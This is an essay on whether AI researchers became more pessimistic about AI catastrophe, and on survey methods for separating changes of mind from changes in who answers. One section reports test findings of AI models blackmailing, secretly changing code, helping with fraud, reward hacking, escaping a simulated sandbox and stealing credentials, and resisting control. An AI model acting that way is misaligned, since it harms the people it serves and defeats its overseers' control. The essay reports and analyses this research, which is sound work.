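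According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he also qualified the 2026 statement, calling the risk from existing models low and saying he was worried about future systems that improve themselves. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the figure was his own and not Anthropic's.

Even less is on record for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The commenter who mentioned Hubinger's 80% also put Kokotajlo at 65% some two years earlier, again without naming an event. In 2026 Kokotajlo gave no number but said, according to Smartmania, that superintelligence would have almost godlike power, that probably nobody would control it, and that this must not happen. Both statements are very pessimistic, but there is no way to tell which is more so.

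### Why some researchers became more hopeful about alignment

Christiano argued in 2023 that companies might prevent AI takeover without any new laws, because customers want products that do what they ask and even modestly worried employees would insist on some precautions. He was far from sure of this, and thought it unclear whether models would learn to deceive their trainers and whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly.

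Models released in the following years gave this argument some support. They usually interpret requests as people intend them, and even Hubinger thinks they currently pose little risk. An optimist can extend the argument to stronger systems. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, its faults appear while they are still fairly harmless. Developers fix them and use the improved models to help supervise the next generation. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could then reveal a deceptive plan even when the model's behaviour looks perfect.

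*AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, a podcast compilation from Wiblin and Rodriguez (2025), includes researcher Holden Karnofsky's argument that misaligned AI probably won't kill us all and his warning that even aligned AI is dangerous. Because the argument concerns only misalignment, someone could accept it without lowering their p(doom) by much.

New research plans are a weaker reason for hope, at least so far. There is no established method for building the caring AI that Hinton wants. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together could do better. If three each had a 40% chance and failed independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one succeeded. But they would probably fail for related reasons. Patel describes the remaining plan as having AI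 systems solve the problem themselves while their capabilities are rapidly increasing.

### Why others became less hopeful

Faster progress could undermine the step-by-step argument. Christiano expects that if AI takes over all AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the introduction of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers would then face a huge jump in capability instead of a small one, and fixes that worked on one generation of models might fail on the next.

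Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on black holes, doubts that this will happen. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), he argues that present systems improve at objectives people give them, while great scientific advances come from new concepts for which nobody could have written down an objective. AI has helped improve parts of its own training machinery, but under human direction. He compares this to biology, where chemists can make many components of a living cell but not a cell that sustains itself.

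Klainerman and Christiano drew different conclusions from the wave of AI-written mathematics in autumn 2026. Christiano took it as a sign that superintelligence could be close, while Klainerman thought that even correct proofs of famous conjectures would not show that AI can invent theories. They disagree about whether progress in AI needs new concepts or mostly a lot of competent trial and error. If trial and error is enough, Klainerman could be right about mathematics and still underestimate the danger.

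Deceptive and harmful behaviour in tests has been another reason for pessimism. Christiano explains that developers train AI agents by rewarding them for success, so an agent may learn to pursue reward itself, and might hide its tracks or resist control to get more. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* lists behaviour that Anthropic found in simulations, including blackmail, secret changes to code and help with fraud. Financial Express describes another Anthropic experiment, in which a model trained in an environment where it could exploit flaws in its reward system later broke out of a simulated sandbox and stole credentials.

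These were controlled tests, and researchers built some of them to see whether a model would misbehave. An optimist can reasonably reply that safety research is supposed to find such faults early. That reply is weaker when developers lack the time to look for the faults they know about. Eastern Eye also reported that Anthropic found it was struggling to check new training environments as fast as it created them, and that Claude models had reached real computer systems through badly configured tests.

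Competition makes it harder to take that time. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, wrote that people there understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first". Christiano adds that if a company slowed down, someone could steal its models or methods and carry on. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said, however, that companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem and should "just slow down" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post).

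Alarming events can make people less pessimistic about competition. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* reports that incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face, which Coxon called "warning shots", had made him more hopeful that American companies would cooperate. He still did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race. The worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study had reacted similarly when governments began to pay attention.

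A person's overall estimate of catastrophe can rise even when the worst scenarios become less likely. Suppose that in 2023 someone gives a 50% chance to futures in which AI stalls or governments handle it unusually well, and sees no risk of catastrophe in them. She gives a 10% chance to a sudden and uncontrollable leap in AI, with a 90% risk of catastrophe, and a 40% chance to something in between, with a 30% risk. Her overall estimate is 21%. Two years later she has ruled out both the best and the worst futures, so her estimate rises to 30%, the risk in the middle one. She could truthfully say that alignment looks easier than in her worst fears and that she is more worried.

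### Who speaks, and what reaches the public

Within two days of Coxon's resignation post, Hubinger's estimate could pass for the independent opinions of three researchers. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Hubinger replied the next day with an estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributed the result to Coxon. iFeng also attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon. Derbyshire then asked Hinton about the number, and Semafor reported his answer as echoing it.

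Klainerman reports that Coxon's thread received more than 170 million views within days. A researcher who had concluded that the risk was still 3% would not have attracted such an audience, and probably would not have posted at all, because people seldom announce that they have not changed their minds. Suppose that among 100 researchers, 15 become more worried, 15 become less worried by the same amount, and 70 do not change their views. If five of the first group and one of the second speak publicly, newspapers will find five researchers who became more worried for every one who became less worried, although average opinion has not changed.

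Campaigns that publish researchers' statements also select whose views appear. Palisade Research, which acknowledges that its sample is not representative, had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 when Smartmania reported on the series. Two of the 12 included the estimates mentioned earlier, about 50% from Irving and at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his own figure "ridiculously high". Smartmania gives no numerical estimates from the other ten. Even if all ten had given one, a single round of interviews could not show how their views had changed.

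Employees have reasons to sound calmer or more worried than they are. According to the Reuters report, participants said their companies celebrated people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate their concern, and a change in what companies tolerate could be mistaken for a change in belief.

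On the other side, a safety researcher's work seems more important if the danger is great, and many outsiders suspect that AI companies call their products dangerous to advertise their power. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade's interviewees insisted that their fears were sincere. Coxon, who had just left his job and no longer had an employer's product to promote, also denied that the warnings were marketing.

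Researchers' views on risk also affect whether they stay at a company. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only participant from Anthropic, had already left the company because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. A company could therefore lose the staff who do not think the danger is manageable, and its employees would then sound more hopeful on average even if none of them had changed their minds.

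Coxon's statement deserves some extra weight for another reason. Most alignment researchers chose their work because they were already worried, so their warnings are weak evidence of how working with advanced AI affects a person's beliefs. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. If he became alarmed during that work, his case is better evidence that working on the technology can change a person's mind. But he has not said publicly what probability of catastrophe he would have given when he started, and thousands of people with similar jobs did not resign.

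CBS News reports that more than 1,300 AI company employees signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They far outnumber the people Palisade interviewed, and they signed before Coxon resigned. Signing did not require an estimate of the risk, though, so people who put it at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign sincerely.

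## How to separate a change of mind from a change in who is asked

The claim that AI researchers became more pessimistic can mean that individual researchers raised their estimates or that the average estimate in the profession rose. The average can rise even if every current researcher becomes slightly less worried, because many very worried people may join the field.

Public opinion can change because individuals change their minds or because the population changes. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, pointed out that people often overlook the second cause. He separated the two effects in American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988 and found that both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views. Population turnover contributed steadily, while the effect of individual change was erratic from one survey to the next.

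The right measure depends on why we are asking. To learn how the events of 2023 to 2025 affected the people who lived through them, we need to know how much those same people changed their views. A minister who wants to know what the field believes now needs its current average, regardless of who has joined or left.

### Splitting a change into two parts

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for comparing death rates in populations with different mixes of age, sex and race. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, set out its algebra, which works equally well for estimates of AI risk. Divide the respondents into groups, and let s be a group's share of respondents and m its mean estimate. The change in the overall mean is then the sum, over all groups, of two parts:

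Change within groups = average s × change in m

Change in composition = change in s × average m

"Average" here means halfway between the values for the two years. In this invented example, safety specialists become a larger part of the sample while both groups become less worried:

| Group | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 | Mean in 2023 | Mean in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety specialists | 10% | 25% | 30% | 27% |
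| Everyone else | 90% | 75% | 10% | 9% |
| All respondents | 100% | 100% | 12% | 13.5% |

The overall mean rises by 1.5 percentage points, which the formula splits as follows:

Within groups: 0.175 × (−3) + 0.825 × (−1) = −1.35 points

Composition: 0.15 × 28.5 − 0.15 × 9.5 = +2.85 points

If changes within the groups reflect changes of mind, people became less worried by 1.35 points on average. The overall level of worry in the survey still rose because specialists made up a larger share of respondents.

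Using halfway values is a convention. If we use the 2023 shares and means throughout, the parts are −1.2 and +3.0, which leaves −0.3 unexplained. This remainder exists because the group that grew was also the one whose estimates fell most. Kitagawa also had a version of the method that reports the remainder separately, while halfway values split it equally between the two parts. The remainder is often small. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* finds it negligible in the decline of support for laws against interracial marriage.

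The method works for means, and for the share of people who give an estimate of at least 10%, because each overall figure is a weighted average of the groups' figures. Medians do not combine this way, so we could not split the doubling of the ESPAI median between 2023 and 2024 into a change of mind and a change in who was asked, even if we knew every group's median.

A more serious problem is that people can move between groups. Suppose the same 100 people answer in both years, ten of them safety specialists with a mean of 30% and 90 others with a mean of 10%. Between the surveys, fifteen of the others, who each say 25%, take jobs in AI safety, and nobody's estimate changes. The specialists' mean falls from 30% to 27% because the newcomers are less worried than the people they join. The mean of the remaining 75 falls from 10% to 7% because the people who left were more worried than those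 who stayed. The formula gives −3 points within groups and +3 from composition, although neither the respondents nor their estimates changed.

We can avoid this by grouping people by something that cannot change, such as the year of their first publication or the subject they worked on in 2023. Even then, a group's mean may fall because different members replied, and only a study that follows individuals can rule that out.

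### Reweighting to a fixed population

In the example with 12% and 13.5%, the rise is real if safety specialists actually grew from 10% to 25% of the profession. If they are still 10% of it and only became more willing to answer surveys, the rise is an error, and reweighting can correct it. Each specialist in the 2025 sample counts as 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4 of a person, and everyone else counts as 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. The corrected mean for 2025 is:

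0.10 × 27% + 0.90 × 9% = 10.8%

So the profession's average fell from 12% to 10.8%. The weighting makes the estimate slightly less precise, since 1,000 answers weighted this way are about as informative as 890 unweighted ones.

Survey researchers call this post-stratification. The analyst must know each respondent's group and that group's share of the population. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues) adds the key assumption that, within each group, people who answer have views similar to those of people who don't. This is more plausible when the groups are narrow, but narrower groups have fewer respondents. Dividing the 1,580 respondents of the 2024 ESPAI by six venues, four regions, three career stages and two sexes would make 144 groups averaging about 11 people.

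Reweighting by such traits would probably change the ESPAI results little. In the journal version of their 2023 results, Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. Reweighting also cannot remove a bias that exists within every group. If worried researchers in every region became more likely to reply than their colleagues, the worried share of respondents would rise in every region, and no regional weights could correct it.

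Election polls show how large this effect can be. In a Pew poll in mid-September 2012, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney 51% to 42%. In the next Pew poll, after Obama's poor performance in their first debate, they were tied at 46%. But the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 had also dropped, from 47% to 42%. Pew interviewed different people each time, so it was unclear from the polls alone whether voters had switched sides or Obama's supporters had stopped answering.

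Gelman and colleagues could check this because they had surveyed Xbox users throughout the campaign. More than 83,000 of them had answered at least once before the debate, and had stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they first took part. When the researchers reweighted the answers by demographic traits such as age, sex, race and education, Obama's support still fell by six points in four days, much as in the ordinary polls. When they also reweighted by party, ideology and past vote, it fell by between two and three points. Only 0.5% of the panel switched from Obama to Romney around the debate. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) attributes two-thirds of the apparent swings in the polls to changes in which party's supporters responded.

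A panel run by the research organisation RAND supports the same conclusion. RAND paid panel members for each interview, and about 80% of them responded, compared with under 10% for a typical Pew poll. Among people who backed one of the two main candidates, Obama's support fell from 55% to 48% in Pew's polls, while in RAND's panel it changed much less and never went below 51%.

Gelman describes a short-term feedback in election polls. When a candidate is doing well, his supporters are more willing to respond, so a small real change in opinion looks like a large one. Worried AI researchers may likewise be more willing to take a survey after a month of alarming news.

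To correct for this, AI Impacts would need an equivalent of party loyalty, and the best one is what each person thought about AI risk before the news. Present attitudes are a poor substitute because the news may have changed them. In 2023, Grace and colleagues report, people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for people who had thought little about them. If ChatGPT made researchers think more about the subject and worry more as a result, holding constant the share of people who had thought a lot would remove part of a real change of mind from the results. A panel avoids this problem because each person's attitude was recorded before the change.

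The comparison with elections has limits. Most American voters are attached to a party, while a researcher who first considered AI extinction last year may change her mind easily, so we can't assume that two-thirds of any movement in p(doom) comes from changes in who answers. Survey biases also don't always drift. Gummer (2019) found in *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change* that errors in the mix of birth cohorts in large American and German social surveys stayed fairly small and stable from 1980 to 2012. But a survey could keep the right mix of ages and still attract a larger share of worried people each year.

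### Percentage points or odds

A rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 55% are both five percentage points, but the first changes the odds much more. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rise from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 2.1, from 1/19 to 1/9, while a rise from 50% to 55% multiplies them by only about 1.2.

Odds are a better measure than percentage points of how strongly someone reacted to evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks a new experimental result is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, she should double her odds of catastrophe, whatever they were before. That would take her from 1% to 2%, from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%. Measured in percentage points, a person who started at 50% would seem to have reacted about seventeen times as strongly as one who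 started at 1%, although both treated the evidence the same way.

Percentage points are better than odds for decisions, because the expected number of deaths rises by the same amount with each extra point, whether the estimate goes from 5% to 6% or from 50% to 51%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, one sceptic went from 0.0000001% to 0.0001%, which multiplies the odds by a thousand. A concerned participant went from 60% to 30%, which divides them by 3.5. The sceptic's change was much larger in odds, but it would hardly affect what anyone should do about AI.

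Odds are also awkward to average. At least one in twenty respondents to the 2023 ESPAI's general question put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 0%, and any move up from zero is an infinite proportional increase in odds. An analyst has to replace the zeros with a small number, and which number they choose can determine the result. Reporting a group's change in percentage points therefore makes sense, as does using odds to compare how individual panel members reacted.

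### How many respondents it takes

Suppose the share of researchers who answer at least 10% rises from 45% to 50%. With a separate random sample each year, the number of people needed in each sample is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 is the factor that gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The formula gives about 1,560 people each year. Detecting a change half as large would take about four times as many.

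The ESPAI falls short of this for its general question, which 1,321 people answered in 2023 and probably about 745 in 2024. With samples of those sizes, the survey had only about a 60% chance of detecting a five-point rise.

In a panel, only people who cross the 10% line affect the result. If u is the share who cross it upwards and d the share who cross it downwards, the number needed is roughly:

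n = 7.85 × (u + d) ÷ (u − d)²

| Design | What happens | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | share rises from 45% to 50% | 1,560 each year |
| Panel | 10% cross upwards, 5% downwards | 470 |
| Panel | 15% cross upwards, 10% downwards | 785 |

The larger panel figure may be more realistic, because many people choose round numbers and some will switch between 5% and 10% without meaning much by it. If 2% of participants drop out each month, a panel that needs 470 people after two years must start with about 760.

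These figures only take care of chance, not of changes in who replies.

### A survey that could measure the change

AI Impacts already has a large invitation list and well-tested questions, so it could adapt the ESPAI instead of creating a new survey. At present it draws up a new list each time. The main change would be to keep inviting everyone on the first list, including those who have stopped publishing or joined a company such as OpenAI, and to add each year's new authors as a separate group. The original group would show how opinion changed among people who were already in the field, and comparing it with the newcomers would show the effect of recruitment. AI Impacts should ask respondents for a personal email address, since 8% of the addresses it used in 2023 had already stopped working.

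Each survey would include a panel of about 800 people and a fresh random sample of at least 1,500 others. Everyone would answer the general question about extinction or disempowerment, so that nobody gets a different version the next time. The fresh sample would also be a check on panel conditioning, the effect of taking earlier surveys on panel members' answers. If AI Impacts can still link the answers of people who took the ESPAI in both 2023 and 2024 without breaking its promise of anonymity, it could measure individual change between those years now.

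Each survey round should use exactly the same wording and ask separately when advanced AI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is within ten years of its arrival. The timing question should name calendar years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a possible tendency, based on limited data, for forecasters to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. If a panel member says 2045 in 2025 and 2047 in 2027, her wait is 20 years both times, and an analyst who looked only at the wait would miss that her date had moved.

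AI Impacts should also record the day of each answer. The eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel opened on 20 April 2026 and included a question about how long a task AI could complete by the end of the year. On 8 May, towards the end of the wave, METR added a new Anthropic model to the benchmark used in that question. People who answered after that date may have had information that earlier respondents did not.

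Surveyors should try much harder to reach some of the people who do not reply. AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents far more than its usual $50 and estimating the effect. A larger payment may not be enough, since offering $100 in 2022 did not seem to help, so AI Impacts could also telephone people and ask them only the extinction question. It should choose these people at random from all non-respondents.

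Suppose that 10% of researchers answer normally and 51% of them give at least 10%. AI Impacts then pursues 400 of the others and persuades 240 to answer, of whom 41% give at least 10%. If the 240 are typical of non-respondents, the share for the whole field is:

0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 41% = 42%

The margin of error is almost six points either way, so this would be better at detecting a large bias than measuring a small trend. It would still reduce the share of the field whose views are guesswork from 90% to 36%.

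Before collecting answers, AI Impacts should name one main result, which could be the change in the share of panel members who answer at least 10%. It preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis, so this would be a small addition. Otherwise, an analyst could choose among the mean, the median and the share answering at least 10% for each of four questions about catastrophe. If those twelve results were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level when nothing had changed. They are related, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

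Finally, AI Impacts should publish its results within a few months of each survey. The 2023 results appeared as a preprint after about three months, though the journal version took two years. The 2024 results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, took 21 months, and by then many respondents could have changed their minds again. AI Impacts could first release a short table with each group's size, mean and share of answers above 10%. Kitagawa's method requires only these figures, so anyone could separate changes within groups from changes in composition without seeing individual answers.
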